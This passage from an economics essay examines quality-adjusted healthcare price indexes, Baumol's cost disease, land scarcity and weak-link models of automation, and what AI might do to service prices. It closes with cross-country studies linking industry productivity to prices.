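| 2000–2017 | +0.5% | Dunn and colleagues |
| 2018–2024 | −1.1% | Awesome Capital |

These rows use different indexes, so small differences between them mean little. Most of the recent fall in real healthcare prices came in 2021 and 2022, when general inflation was unusually high and medical prices were slow to follow. By 2024 both general and medical prices were rising 2.5 percent a year. Still, the recent figures show why it is risky to infer prices from spending. Between 2018 and 2024 the real price of healthcare fell by about 6 percent, but healthcare's share of GDP did not fall, because the quantity of care grew 26 percent while real GDP grew 16 percent. CMS likewise attributes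 most of the growth in spending in 2023 and 2024 to greater use of care and changes in the kinds of care people received.

### How the index works and what it misses

For most of the period in which medical prices rose fastest, the Bureau of Labor Statistics tracked the prices of individual items on hospital bills. It chose six items at each sampled hospital: two kinds of room, three other inpatient services (such as an hour in the operating room) and one outpatient service. It recorded their list prices for five years, then drew a new sample. It priced doctors' services by the visit.

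List prices were a poor guide to what hospitals received, because insurers were negotiating ever larger discounts. Cutler and colleagues cite a study of California in which list prices overstated the rise in hospital prices between 1983 and 1988 by 40 percent. The index also left out the prices Medicare and Medicaid paid.

The index also missed savings from shorter stays because it priced a single day in hospital. At a large teaching hospital that supplied its billing records to Cutler and colleagues, the daily price of a room rose 60 percent between 1983 and 1994, while the average stay after a heart attack fell 36 percent. The room cost for the whole stay therefore rose only about 2 percent (1.60 × 0.64 = 1.02), but an index of daily prices would show a 60 percent rise.

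The items also change. A pint of blood in 1990 came with more screening for infections than it had ten years earlier. Only 27 percent of the charges on heart-attack bills at the teaching hospital were for services that had the same billing code eleven years later. Matching services that had only changed names raised this to 78 percent, but some of the rest were new, such as a small pump that temporarily helps the heart. When a new item replaces an old one, statisticians usually link it into the index without allowing for any benefit to the patient.

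Such an index may overstate inflation because medicine has improved, but Cutler and colleagues also consider the effect of insurance. Insured patients pay only a fraction of the cost of their care, so they and their doctors may choose treatments that are worth less than they cost. An index that ignored this would understate the rise in the price of health.

The Bureau has since fixed some of these problems. Its producer price index for hospitals tracks what hospitals are paid for a whole treatment, and hospitals are supposed to report when the treatment changes. Few did so in the early years, perhaps because treatments change a little at a time. Altarum's *HSEI Price Brief July 2026* (2026) describes a broader index, which uses producer prices for hospitals, doctors, nursing homes and home care, and consumer prices for drugs and other items. This index is close to the one CMS uses and is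 a better measure than the medical part of the consumer price index, but it still measures the price of treatments rather than the price of their results.

### The price of a year of life

Suppose an older treatment costs $20,000 and extends the average patient's life by two years, while a newer one costs $40,000 and extends it by five.

| | Older treatment | Newer treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $20,000 | $40,000 |
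| Years of life gained | 2 | 5 |
| Cost per year gained | $10,000 | $8,000 |

Spending has doubled, but the cost per year of life has fallen by a fifth. The three extra years cost even less, about $6,700 each.

In *Are Medical Prices Declining?* (1998), Cutler, McClellan and colleagues applied this idea to heart attacks, because treatment has a clear starting point and survival, the most important outcome, is easy to measure. They used bills from a teaching hospital, which listed every service for a few hundred patients a year. They also used Medicare records, which covered about 230,000 older patients a year in much less detail but which they could link to death records.

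They first built several versions of a service price index, which tracks the cost of care without putting a value on its results. The 2001 extension of the study, which takes the Medicare data up to 1994, gives these yearly changes above general inflation:

| What the index prices | Real change per year |
|---|---|
| Official index, all medical care | +3.4% |
| Official method, heart attacks at the teaching hospital, list prices | +3.3% |
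| Same, with estimated costs instead of list prices | +2.4% |
| Average patient's bill, with the services of the first year | +2.8% |
| Average patient's bill, services updated every year | +0.7% |
| Whole courses of treatment in Medicare, updated every year | +1.7% |
| Cost of living, counting added life | −1.5% |

The official method gave almost the same result for heart attacks at one hospital as for all medical care, which suggests that the lower figures come from the method rather than from an unusual hospital or disease. Even before the researchers put any value on health, updating the services in the index every year cut the increase from 2.8 to 0.7 percent, almost entirely because the index then accounted for shorter stays.

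The last row is a cost-of-living index, which measures how much money would leave a patient as well off with the new care and its cost as with the old care and its cost. Cutler and colleagues calculated it in four steps.

1. They estimated life expectancy after a heart attack. It rose from about five years in 1984 to six in 1994.
2. They put a value of $25,000 on each additional year. After discounting later years by 3 percent a year, the gain was worth $21,597.
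3. They subtracted the increase in Medicare's spending per patient, from $11,483 to $18,165 in constant dollars. That left a net gain of $14,915.
4. They divided the net gain by about $107,000, the resources an older person would use over the original five years, medical care included.

cost-of-living index = 1 − ($21,597 − $6,682) ÷ $107,000 = 0.86

The index fell by 14 percent in ten years, or 1.5 percent a year. Counting improvements in patients' quality of life as well increased the fall to 1.7 percent a year.

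What insured patients pay for care does not reveal how much they value a year of life, so economists infer it from surveys, from the extra pay that people demand for dangerous jobs and from what they spend on safety. Estimates for people of working age were around $75,000 to $150,000. Cutler and colleagues used $25,000 because their patients were old and had damaged hearts. With a value of $10,000 the index fell only 0.2 percent a year, and with $100,000 it fell 13.7 percent a year. It therefore seems fairly safe to say that the index for heart attacks fell, but the rate is close to arbitrary because it depends so heavily on the value chosen.

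The calculation also treats the whole gain in survival as a result of medicine. The study summarises a review of clinical trials that attributes about 60 percent of the fall in deaths in the first month after a heart attack between 1975 and 1995 to changes in treatment, with drugs such as aspirin among the most important. Healthier habits and milder heart attacks could account for some of the rest. As a check, the 1996 version of the study, whose data ended in 1991, subtracted the gain in life expectancy and the rise in spending among older people in general. This cut the net benefit from about $11,000 to $5,000 per patient.

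We can't tell from the study whether the price of a year of life fell, as it did in the invented example, because the study doesn't estimate how long patients would have lived without treatment. The additional year, which cost another $6,682, lowered the average cost per year gained if treatment in 1984 added less than about 1.7 years to the average patient's life, and raised it if treatment added more. The cost-of-living index falls in either case, because it falls whenever the additional year is worth more than it cost.

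### Beyond heart attacks

Heart attacks might be an unusually favorable case, because survival after them improved quickly and some of the best treatments cost very little. But a study of depression reached a similar conclusion, and Healthcare Economist, a blog by a health economist, reports that the quality-adjusted cost of cancer treatment was flat or falling even though its price rose. Rheumatoid arthritis was an exception among the early studies, and a handful of diseases can't show what happened across healthcare as a whole.

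Dauda and colleagues first extended the method to three conditions, using Medicare claims from 2001 to 2014. The cost of treating heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia rose about 1 percent a year faster than general inflation. The quality-adjusted price fell 7.4 percent a year with a year of life valued at $100,000, and 3.1 percent with it valued at $50,000. These falls are not comparable with the 1.5 percent for heart attacks in the earlier study, because Dauda and colleagues divide the dollar gain by the cost of the treatment instead of by everything the patient consumes, which turns a similar gain into a much larger percentage. Their formula would give a price below zero if applied to the earlier heart-attack figures, meaning that a patient in 1994 who paid the full cost of treatment would have been better off than one in 1984 who got it free.

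For the 2022 version, in the journal *Econometrica*, Dunn, Hall and Dauda used more than 8,000 cost-effectiveness studies, which compare a new treatment's cost and health benefits with those of the usual one. They measured the benefits in quality-adjusted life years, where a year in perfect health counts as one and a year in poor health as less. Patients do not all switch to a new treatment at once, so the researchers also estimated how fast treatments spread. In the main version, 2.8 percent of patients move to the new treatment each year:

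price index = 97.2% × (this year's price of the usual treatment ÷ last year's) + 2.8% × (cost of the new treatment − value of the extra health) ÷ cost of the usual treatment

For example, suppose the usual treatment costs $20,000 and its price is steady. A new one costs $25,000 and adds a tenth of a quality-adjusted year of life. If a full year is worth $100,000, the extra health is worth $10,000, so the adjusted price of the new treatment is $15,000, a quarter below the old price. If 2.8 percent of patients switch, the index falls by 0.7 percent that year, even though average spending per patient rises by 0.7 percent. If a full year is worth only $50,000, the extra health is worth $5,000, which equals the extra cost, and the index does not change.

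Dunn and colleagues found that, across all conditions, quality-adjusted medical prices fell 1.33 percent a year relative to general inflation between 2000 and 2017, whereas the official figures showed a rise of 0.53 percent a year. Over the 17 years, the quality-adjusted measure fell about 20 percent and the official one rose 9 percent.

The result is more fragile than the one for heart attacks, as the paper's *Supplement to "Are Medical Care Prices Still Declining?"* makes clear:

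| Version of the index | Year of life worth $50,000 | $100,000 | $150,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | +0.67% | −1.33% | −3.26% |
| Studies from high-income countries only, different averaging | +0.89% | −0.69% | −2.23% |
| Same, without harmful or poor-value innovations and the 5% with the largest price falls | +0.61% | −0.45% | −1.54% |
| Main data, if use shifts strongly towards the best-value treatments | −0.50% | −13.03% | −17.62% |

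At $50,000 a year, most versions show medical care getting more expensive. That value is twice what Cutler and colleagues used for heart-attack patients, so it is not absurdly low. The choice of studies could also affect the result, because researchers don't pick treatments for cost-effectiveness studies at random, and a treatment may do less for ordinary patients than it did in a trial. The paper probably shows that official indexes overstate the rise in the price of health, since they leave out nearly all improvements in patients' outcomes, but it is much weaker evidence that the price fell.

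Even at the central estimate, with prices falling 1.33 percent a year, a price takes about 52 years to halve. Altman's 2021 essay described the prices of necessities halving every two years.

The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the national accounts, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics have moved part of the way towards pricing health by building experimental indexes by disease. These track the total cost of treating a condition, so they record a saving when patients get the same care outside hospital for less. But according to Dauda and colleagues, they do not adjust for the results of treatment, and economists have not agreed on how best to do so. Without that adjustment, pricing by disease can make inflation look higher. Between 1984 and 1994, Medicare's cost per heart attack rose 4.6 percent a year in real terms, faster than the official index for medical care, because patients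 were getting more intensive treatment.

### Why the bill still rises

In 1984 Medicare paid an average of $26,661 in constant dollars for a patient who had angioplasty, in which a doctor opens a blocked artery with a small balloon. By 1994 it paid $19,309, or 28 percent less. But angioplasty was rare in 1984, when 89 percent of patients received only drugs, monitoring and advice, at an average cost of $10,155. By 1994 that share had fallen to 53 percent. Even at its lower 1994 price, angioplasty cost nearly twice as much as the treatment most patients had received in 1984.

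Households pay for this whether or not they fall ill. They finance 28 percent of national health spending directly, according to the California Health Care Foundation, and bear much of the rest through lower wages and higher taxes. An insurance premium covers the average cost of everyone's current treatment. If new treatments give a few patients several more years of life, everyone's premium rises, and adjusting a price index for quality doesn't help the others pay it.

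Cutler and colleagues accept this point. They suggest that a government deciding how much to raise pensions might instead ask how much more income people would need to pay for current medical care and still buy as much of everything else. By that measure, the cost of a heart attack rose by $6,682, with no deduction for the added year of life. The economist James Tobin objected that people who live longer need more money because they have to buy groceries for longer. Cutler and colleagues reply that healthier people can work for longer, and that a longer life is surely worth something. Both replies are reasonable, but a retired person on a fixed pension would still have to pay a higher premium from the same income.

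A related objection is that nobody can choose to buy the older, cheaper care. Someone who would rather have 1984's heart-attack treatment at its 1984 price, and spend the difference on rent, can't find a hospital that offers it or an insurer that sells a policy limited to it. A price index that subtracts the full value of the improvement in treatment therefore overstates the gain to anyone who would have turned the improvement down.

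This objection is strongest for insurance and hospital care. It is weaker for drugs, because older ones often remain on sale as cheap generic copies. Many people would also refuse the older care if they had a heart attack, even if they would like to pay the older premium while they are well. But the objection seems right for a family with little money to spare, because a treatment that works three times as well for twice the price isn't a bargain for people who can't pay for it.

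New treatments would lower household bills if they were cheaper as well as better, but so far most have not been. Of the 10,611 comparisons in the supplement by Dunn and colleagues, about two thirds involved a new treatment that improved health and cost more, and only about a fifth involved one that improved health and cost less. Altman's bet on cheaper healthcare relies on AI contributing to the smaller group, through cures that replace long and expensive treatment. But cures don't necessarily lower spending. New drugs now cure most patients with hepatitis C, a chronic liver infection, yet Dauda and colleagues name hepatitis among the conditions for which innovation has been a key reason that spending grew so quickly.

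## The theory of why some prices fall and others rise

In 1967, the American economist William Baumol published a model that is now the best-known explanation of why healthcare got more expensive while televisions got cheaper. In his model, the price of a service rises because other industries improve, even if the people who provide it waste nothing and work as well as ever. Scarce land and single tasks that machines can't yet do can also keep prices high, for different reasons.

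### Baumol's model

*Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (Baumol, 1967) divides the economy into two sectors. Output per hour of work grows steadily in the progressive sector and stays the same in the stagnant one. To keep the mathematics simple, Baumol assumes that labour is the only cost and that everyone earns the same hourly wage.

If a worker earns a wage w and makes A units an hour, each unit costs w/A. Competition keeps the price close to the cost, so:

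price of the service ÷ price of the good = (w ÷ A of the service) ÷ (w ÷ A of the good) = A of the good ÷ A of the service

If factory workers double their output per hour and teachers' output stays the same, teaching doubles in price relative to factory goods. The wage cancels out of the price ratio, so this holds whatever happens to wages or general inflation. If the productivity gap widens by 2 percent a year, the relative price of teaching doubles in 35 years and rises about sevenfold in a century.

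The usual illustration is a string quartet. Beethoven's String Quartet No. 14 took four players 40 minutes in 1826, or 2.66 hours of labour, and it took the same in 2010. Helland and Tabarrok calculate that the average real wage of a production worker rose from $1.14 an hour to $26.44 between those years. At those wages, the labour in one performance cost $3.02 in 1826 and $70.33 in 2010, about 23 times as much. The musicians were no less efficient, but rising productivity in other industries had raised wages there, and musicians' pay had to rise too or they would have taken other jobs.

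Baumol's argument therefore depends on wages in the two sectors rising together. He reasons that workers can change jobs, so an industry whose pay keeps falling behind will eventually lose its staff. That is plausible over several decades but not always over one. In a later lecture, *Health Care as a Handicraft Industry*, Baumol (1995) reports that the median doctor's real income fell slightly between 1975 and 1988. Medical prices rose quickly in the 1980s, but higher pay for the typical doctor can't have been the reason in those years.

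Real industries have costs other than labour. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) uses a model in which machines do some tasks and people do the rest. Public services use more labour than private industry does, so their cost still rises when labour gets more expensive relative to machines. But the price follows wages less closely as machines do more of the work.

Baumol argues that some industries improve slowly because much of what people pay for is a worker's attention, as in teaching. Buyers of an air conditioner neither know nor care how many hours went into it, but parents worry when a school class grows to 50 pupils. The 1995 lecture adds that some work is hard to standardise. Robots can help build thousands of identical cars, but a mechanic must find out what is wrong with each damaged one, as a doctor must with each patient. AI may well take over this kind of diagnosis. Human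 attention is harder to replace, because that depends on what patients and parents will accept.

### Affordable for whom?

Helland and Tabarrok describe the quartet as "costlier but not less affordable". Its real price rose 23-fold between 1826 and 2010, but an average worker had to work 2.66 hours to pay for the players' time in both years. Most other things took far fewer hours of work to buy by 2010, so the later worker could hire the quartet and buy much more with the rest of their pay.

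In an article for Policy Options, Baumol recounts a note in which the economist Joan Robinson made a similar point to him. If productivity is rising almost everywhere, even slowly, almost everything takes less human labour than it used to, and labour is what we really give up to produce things.

In a 1995 lecture, Baumol extended the price trends of the time to 2040, assuming that Americans would keep consuming healthcare, education and everything else in the same proportions. Healthcare would grow from 12 percent of GDP in 1990 to more than 35 percent, and education from under 7 percent to nearly 30. People would still have much more of everything. Baumol put the increase at more than 3.5-fold, although the 2 percent yearly growth he assumed gives only about 2.7-fold over fifty years. He did not offer this as a forecast, and healthcare's share has grown much more slowly than in his projection,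 reaching only 18 percent of GDP by 2024.

This is true of the average worker, but how affordable services become for a particular household depends on how its wage moves relative to the wages of the people who provide them. In America, unskilled pay fell well behind blue-collar pay between 1919 and 2019, according to the wage data Pooley and Tupy used to measure food prices. If a repair took one hour of blue-collar labour in both years, its price in hours of work stayed the same for a blue-collar customer but rose by about half for an unskilled one.

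People on fixed pensions are even worse off, because their incomes don't rise with wages. Baumol knew that his reassurance did not cover everyone. In 1967 he wrote that higher tuition fees undoubtedly caused serious hardship for poorer students, and in *Policy Options* he expected that governments would have to pay for some of poor people's care. *Revisiting Baumol's Disease* also asks what can be done when growing inequality leaves poorer people unable to afford personal services. Even if a society can afford healthcare for everyone, it still has to agree on who pays, and voters may reject the taxes needed.

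### How demand decides what people spend

A higher relative price can make people spend either more or less on a service. Suppose a household spends $20 on services and $80 on goods. Wages then triple. The price of goods stays the same because factories have tripled their output per hour, while the price of services triples. The household now has $300 and might respond in any of these ways:

| The household's choice | Spending on services | Services bought | Goods bought |
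|---|---|---|---|
| Buys both in the old proportions | $129 (43%) | 2.1 times as many | 2.1 times as many |
| Spends the same share on services | $60 (20%) | Same number | 3 times as many |
| Halves the share it spends on services | $30 (10%) | Half as many | 3.4 times as many |

Baumol expected higher education to roughly follow the pattern in the top row, because a degree had become necessary for many good jobs and families would pay for it. He put theatres, handmade pottery and grand houses that need a large staff at the other extreme. Their rising costs were turning them into luxuries or driving them out of the market.

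In his model, workers move to where the spending goes. If people keep buying in the old proportions, as in the top row, more and more of them have to work in the stagnant sector, and the growth of the whole economy slows towards zero. Recent job figures look a little like this. According to Haver Analytics' *AI, Baumol, and the Healthcare Hump*, employment in health and social care has grown three to four times as fast as total employment in the United States, Britain and Japan since the end of 2023. But Haver attributes most of that to ageing populations and pandemic backlogs, which would have raised employment even without any difference in productivity between sectors.

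Higher incomes also affect demand directly, since people who already have enough food and clothing may want to spend more on their health. Helland and Tabarrok argue that this extra demand can raise the price further, because a growing service has to use workers and buildings that are less suited to it. In schooling, the higher cost seems to have mattered more than higher incomes. *Disease or Utopia?* (2014) found that rising productivity in American manufacturing led to fewer teachers per pupil.

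### Recordings and other substitutes

Tyler Cowen, the economist who questioned Altman about household budgets, rejected Baumol's argument in a 1996 article. According to *The cost disease and classical music* (2011), he argued that richer audiences may buy more concerts even at higher prices, that orchestras now offer more variety and better playing, and that technology lets musicians reach many more people. In *Arts*, an encyclopedia entry, Cowen gives the example of broadcasting, which brings a quartet to millions of listeners instead of hundreds. *Do Artists Suffer from a Cost-Disease?* (Cowen and Grier, 1996) adds that artists can become more productive by having new ideas.

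Helland and Tabarrok reply that a recording is a different product from a concert. They compare a concert ticket at about $100 with a recording of the same piece at $10 or less, and conclude that at least some listeners don't regard the two as close substitutes. Replacing concerts with recordings is substitution rather than productivity growth, because it doesn't make a concert any cheaper to put on.

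They are right about the price of concerts. But Cowen's objection matters more to anyone who just wants to hear Beethoven, because for that person the price of music has fallen to almost nothing. (Baumol had already granted in 1967 that the mass media had created "close substitutes for live performance".) Similarly, if AI advice becomes to a doctor's visit what a recording is to a concert, visits could keep getting more expensive while the cost of finding out what is wrong with you falls sharply. AI advice would help much less with operations or nursing, where patients need a person or a capable robot in the room.

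Part of Cowen's case also holds for live music. Air travel lets a quartet play in more cities in a year, and bigger halls spread the players' wages over more listeners. If the audience grew from 200 in 1826 to 2,000 in 2010, wages per listener would have risen only 2.3-fold instead of 23-fold. Playing to more listeners is a gain in productivity, but halls can't keep growing forever.

Coey (2025) points out that as a service gets more expensive relative to what machines can make, inventors have more to gain from finding a substitute for it. Today's list of stagnant services may therefore change, but the incentive alone doesn't guarantee that anyone will succeed. Nursing homes have been expensive for a long time, and most people who need one still have no good alternative.

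### Why land is different

In Baumol's model, a service's price is high because of the labour it needs. Land needs no labour to produce, but its price can rise as long as buyers get richer, because a higher price doesn't create more land.

A hypothetical city has 1,000 building plots, each with room for one house, and more than 1,000 households that want to live there. The price of a house settles at about what the thousandth-highest bidder will pay, say $400,000. If a house costs $250,000 to build, builders will bid the price of each plot up to $150,000.

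| | Construction | Land | Price of the house |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | $250,000 | $150,000 | $400,000 |
| Robots cut construction costs | $100,000 | $300,000 | $400,000 |
| Buyers also get richer and double their bids | $100,000 | $700,000 | $800,000 |

If robots cut the cost of building each house by $150,000 but there are still only 1,000 houses, buyers pay as much as before. The same households outbid the same rivals, so the saving goes to whoever owned the land.

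The result is very different if builders can add homes. At the edge of a town with plenty of spare land at $20,000 a plot, competition would bring the price of a new house down from $270,000 to $120,000. Most places are somewhere in between. Cheaper construction could also make land less scarce by making tall buildings profitable on more plots, as long as the law allows them. Faster transport would also help by bringing more land within reach of jobs.

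A product can get cheaper even when the supply of land is limited. Crops, for example, got much cheaper over the past century, partly because farmers learned to harvest more from each acre. Flats similarly put more homes on each plot. But people also pay for a home's neighbourhood, and nobody can add land within walking distance of a particular school or park.

### Weak links

Slow improvement in one task can also keep a single product from getting cheaper. Baumol's 1995 lecture gives television as an example. Transmitting a programme had become very cheap, so performers and other live work took up a growing share of the budget. As a result, the total cost of broadcasting rose about as fast as the cost of live performance.

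Economists call such tasks weak links: production can't do without them, so the slowest to improve limits the whole. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use a formula that looks like this for two tasks:

Y = (Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + Y₂^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, and Y₁ and Y₂ are the amounts of each task. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of the other. When σ is zero, more of one task can't make up for less of the other at all, just as extra wheels can't make up for a missing engine. When σ is below one, output stays limited even if one task becomes free and unlimited.

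With σ at 0.5, the formula simplifies to Y = 1 ÷ (1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂), which gives these results:

| Automated task | Human task | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 20 | 10 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 9.1 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 20 | 20 |

A tenfold improvement in the automated task less than doubles output, and unlimited improvement only just doubles it. Output rises more in the last row, to four times its initial level, because the workers who used to do the automated task have moved to the human one.

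How tight the limit is depends on σ and on how many tasks machines take over. If machines do a share β of all tasks in unlimited amounts, and workers are equally good at all the others, output can rise by at most this factor:

(1 ÷ (1 − β))^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main value for the elasticity σ. At that value, automating half of all tasks raises output at most 2.7-fold, automating 90 percent raises it at most 27-fold, and automating 99 percent raises it at most about 720-fold, so most of the possible gain comes from automating the last few tasks. The results also depend heavily on σ. If it were 0.9, automating just half of the tasks could raise output a thousandfold.

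The case for a low σ rests partly on what happened to computers. Computing power grew enormously, but Jones and Tonetti report that the share of US business income paid for computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. The price of computing fell faster than its use grew, as one would expect if computing can't replace most other tasks. Most estimates of how easily capital replaces labour are also below one. This evidence is reasonable for past machines but weaker for AI, which might get around a weak link instead of speeding it up, for instance by finding a drug that makes an operation unnecessary.

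Coey also warns that if weak links slow economic growth, that would not mean AI had achieved little. In Coey's example, an economy produces only houses and computer code, and only the coders get more productive. Measured growth eventually falls to zero because code becomes so cheap that it hardly counts in the total, but by then people may be far richer. This is correct as a point about growth statistics, but how much richer people become again depends on how easily they can substitute code for houses. If they need the two in fixed proportions, as in Coey's simplest version, unlimited code only doubles their standard of living. Families who are short of housing would gain mainly because some coders had become builders.

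### A doctor's visit with AI

Suppose a visit to the doctor takes 60 minutes of human work, including notes, test results and billing, and labour costs $60 an hour. AI then takes over 45 of the 60 minutes. The labour cost of a visit falls from $60 to $15, or by 75 percent. If real wages grow 2 percent a year from then on and nobody automates anything further, the cost climbs again:

| Years after the change | Real hourly wage | Labour cost without AI | Labour cost with AI | Work needed to pay for it, with AI |
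|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $60 | $60 | $15 | 15 minutes |
| 35 | $120 | $120 | $30 | 15 minutes |
| 70 | $240 | $240 | $60 | 15 minutes |

After 70 years the labour cost is back at $60, because 1.02 multiplied by itself 70 times is almost exactly four. If AI made wages grow 4 percent a year, this would take only about 35 years. So a single round of automation, even a very large one, doesn't stop the real price from rising. But it permanently reduces the time that someone whose wage keeps up with the average must work to pay for a visit. In year 70 that person still needs only 15 minutes instead of an hour, while someone whose real wage never grew needs a full hour again.

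The whole bill would fall by less than 75 percent even at the start, because it also covers the AI system, rooms and equipment. Doctors might also spend the time they save on longer conversations with patients, which would improve the visit without making it cheaper.

If automation continues, the labour cost depends on how fast the remaining minutes of human work fall compared with how fast wages rise. If wages grow by 2 percent a year and the minutes fall by about 2 percent, the labour cost stays at $15. If the minutes fall by 5 percent a year instead, the cost drops by about 3 percent a year. Reducing the last few minutes still saves a large share of the remaining labour cost, since going from 15 minutes to one cuts it by 93 percent.

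If AI and robots can do every task in a service, the Baumol effect ends for that service because its price no longer depends on wages. The price then depends on the cost of computing, energy, equipment, materials and land, plus whatever profit the seller can charge. If AI and robots can do every task in the economy, Baumol's assumption that wages rise with productivity may also fail, because employers would have little reason to pay a person more than a machine costs.

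## Comparisons of prices and productivity across industries

In Baumol's model, the faster an industry's productivity grows compared with other industries, the more its prices should fall relative to theirs. Economists have tested this prediction on dozens of industries in the United States, Europe and Japan. Prices moved in the predicted direction almost everywhere, but the share of a productivity gain that reached buyers differed widely between countries. The test is also flawed because statisticians use an industry's price index to calculate its productivity, so a mistake in the index can produce the predicted pattern.

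### Goods and services since 1950

In the government data that Helland and Tabarrok collected, the real price of home appliances in the United States fell to about a seventh of its 1950 level by 2016, and the real price of new vehicles halved. A home microwave oven cost $1,295 in 1955, or about $11,600 in 2016 dollars, and a better one now costs little more than $100. But car repair got 75 percent more expensive between 1950 and 2016. The real price of legal, accounting and other professional services more than tripled, and that of higher education rose almost sixfold.

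Car making and car repair are a useful pair because both industries work on the same machine, yet their prices moved in opposite directions. (Cars also break down less often than they did, so the price of a repair overstates the increase in what drivers spend on repairs.)

The overall price index for consumer goods fell from 100 in 1950 to 53 in 2016, while the index for services rose from 100 to 157. Services became about three times as expensive relative to goods. Helland and Tabarrok compare this change with productivity. Between 1950 and 2010, output per hour in manufacturing rose sixfold relative to that in health, education and government services. Healthcare's price relative to goods also rose about sixfold. The close match is probably partly luck, because nobody measures the output of schools and governments well.

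Telecommunications, air travel and car rental are the only services in these data with significant price declines. The Bureau of Economic Analysis counts them as services because customers can't store them, but they rely mostly on equipment, and customers don't pay for a worker's undivided attention. A pilot's hour, for example, serves everyone on the plane. Conversely, production of some goods has improved little. Growers have greatly raised strawberry yields since 1950, but nobody has managed to domesticate huckleberries, so people still have to find and pick them in the wild.

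These examples can't show how general the pattern is, because Helland and Tabarrok chose items to span the range from large price falls to large increases. It is also easy to find, after the fact, something that three cheap services have in common. A better test uses all industries with available data.

### Nordhaus's test

The economist William Nordhaus (2006), in *Baumol's Diseases*, used data on 67 US industries from 1948 to 2001. In simplified form, his equation for prices is:

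growth in an industry's price = constant + coefficient × growth in its productivity

A coefficient of zero would mean that an industry's productivity growth is unrelated to its price growth. A coefficient of −1 would mean that if one industry's productivity grows a percentage point faster than another's, its prices rise a point more slowly, so buyers get the whole gain.

Nordhaus estimated the equation with labour productivity and again with total factor productivity. He used average growth over the whole 53 years and over four shorter periods, divided at 1959, 1973 and 1989 to limit the influence of booms and recessions. He also estimated the equation separately for 14 broad groups of industries and for 28 industries whose output is relatively easy to measure.

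Hartwig (2010), who repeated the test for Switzerland in *'Baumol's Diseases'*, reports that the coefficients were on average only slightly weaker than −1, so an extra point of productivity growth went with about a point less price growth. Nordhaus concluded that "consumers capture virtually all the gains from technological change". At a coefficient of −1, an industry's relative price falls by almost two thirds if its productivity grows two points a year faster than in the rest of the economy for 50 years.

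Nordhaus also found that wages rose at nearly the same rate across industries, as Baumol had assumed. An extra percentage point of labour productivity growth went with only about 0.04 points of extra wage growth, so workers in fast-improving industries kept almost none of the gain.

Buyers shifted towards what had become cheaper, contrary to Baumol's simplifying assumption that people keep buying goods and services in the same proportions. For each extra point of labour productivity growth, an industry's real output grew about 0.7 points faster. Because output sped up by less than productivity, hours or jobs grew about 0.3 points more slowly.

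This test uses prices of value added rather than the prices shoppers pay. Value added is an industry's sales minus what it buys from other industries, so a bakery's value added excludes the cost of flour. Using these prices helps to show which industry made the improvement, but a large fall in the price of a farm's value added may hardly change the price of bread, as happened with wheat after 1980. The test also does not separate automation from other sources of productivity growth.

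### Other explanations for the pattern

Helland and Tabarrok ran a similar comparison on 139 US industries from 1987 to 2016, using total factor productivity. Prices again rose most where productivity grew least. Computer makers had large productivity gains and falling prices, while measured productivity in pharmaceuticals fell and prices rose.

They then looked for other causes. To measure regulation, they used a database that estimates how many federal rules apply to each industry, based on the text of the Code of Federal Regulations. Industries that came under more rules did not tend to have larger price increases. To measure market power, they used the share of sales that goes to an industry's four largest firms. Prices rose slightly more where this share had grown, but the relationship disappeared when they excluded the tobacco industry and the petroleum and coal products industry.

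The kind of workers an industry employs mattered more. Helland and Tabarrok sorted industries into quarters by productivity growth and again by the proportion of workers with a college education. Prices rose fastest in industries that were in the bottom quarter for productivity growth and the top quarter for education. Graduates' pay had risen quickly, and these industries had no productivity gains to offset it. Slow productivity growth raises prices less in industries where pay has also grown slowly, such as those that employ bus drivers. Chip designers are expensive, but productivity in their industry has grown so fast that chips have become cheaper.

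This is good evidence against the idea that federal regulation explains why services in general became more expensive than goods. It is much weaker evidence about housing or healthcare in particular. Cities and states write most of the rules on what people may build and who may practise medicine, and these are not in the federal code. National market shares also don't show when a hospital has no competitor within an hour's drive. The industries that Helland and Tabarrok list include farms, food factories, restaurants and hospitals, but well over half are in manufacturing, and construction is missing.

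### Results from other countries

Hartwig's Swiss study covers 42 industries. A later one, Hartwig (2019), in *Further insights into 'Baumol's disease' in Japan*, covers 46. The most recent European test, by Hennessy, Lawless and O'Connor, in *Productivity growth in Europe*, uses 16 broad sectors in each of 16 countries. All three found that prices grew more slowly where labour productivity grew faster:

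| Place and period | Coefficient, average growth over the whole period | Coefficient, shorter periods |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1973–2005 | −0.85 | −0.64 (four periods) |
| Switzerland, 1991–2007 | −0.40 | −0.16 (four periods); −0.22 (single years) |
| 16 European countries, 1995–2020 | – | −0.18 (single years) |

The results with total factor productivity were −0.77 and −0.55 for Japan and only −0.05 for the 16 European countries. Swiss data don't allow the calculation. Hennessy and colleagues also cite an earlier test by Hartwig, who found strong evidence of the same pattern in ten European countries from 1970 to 2005.

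Much of the difference between these numbers and Nordhaus's comes from how long a period the researchers measured growth over. In Japan and Switzerland, the coefficient is much larger over the whole period. A firm that has one good year may not cut its prices until later, if at all, and in a recession output per worker falls simply because firms keep staff they temporarily don't need. The estimates for shorter periods also remove each industry's average growth rate, so they show whether an industry's price falls when its productivity grows unusually fast *for that industry*, while Baumol's argument is about lasting differences between industries. The whole-period results are the better guide to what happens over decades.

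Random errors in yearly data probably weaken the European result as well. When Hennessy and colleagues combined the countries into a single series for each sector, which lets some of these errors cancel out, the coefficient for labour productivity went from −0.18 to −0.52.

Even so, Swiss buyers seem to have received much less of the gain than American ones. With a coefficient of −0.40, productivity growth that is two points a year above average for 50 years lowers an industry's relative price by only a third. Hartwig's figures for five industries show where the pattern holds and where it fails (the prices include general inflation):

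| Swiss industry | Productivity, per year | Price, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | +11.2% | −5.3% |
| Insurance | +4.6% | −0.9% |
| Financial intermediation, mainly banking | +3.8% | +3.5% |
| Manufacturing | +2.9% | +0.5% |
| Health and social work | +0.1% | +1.5% |

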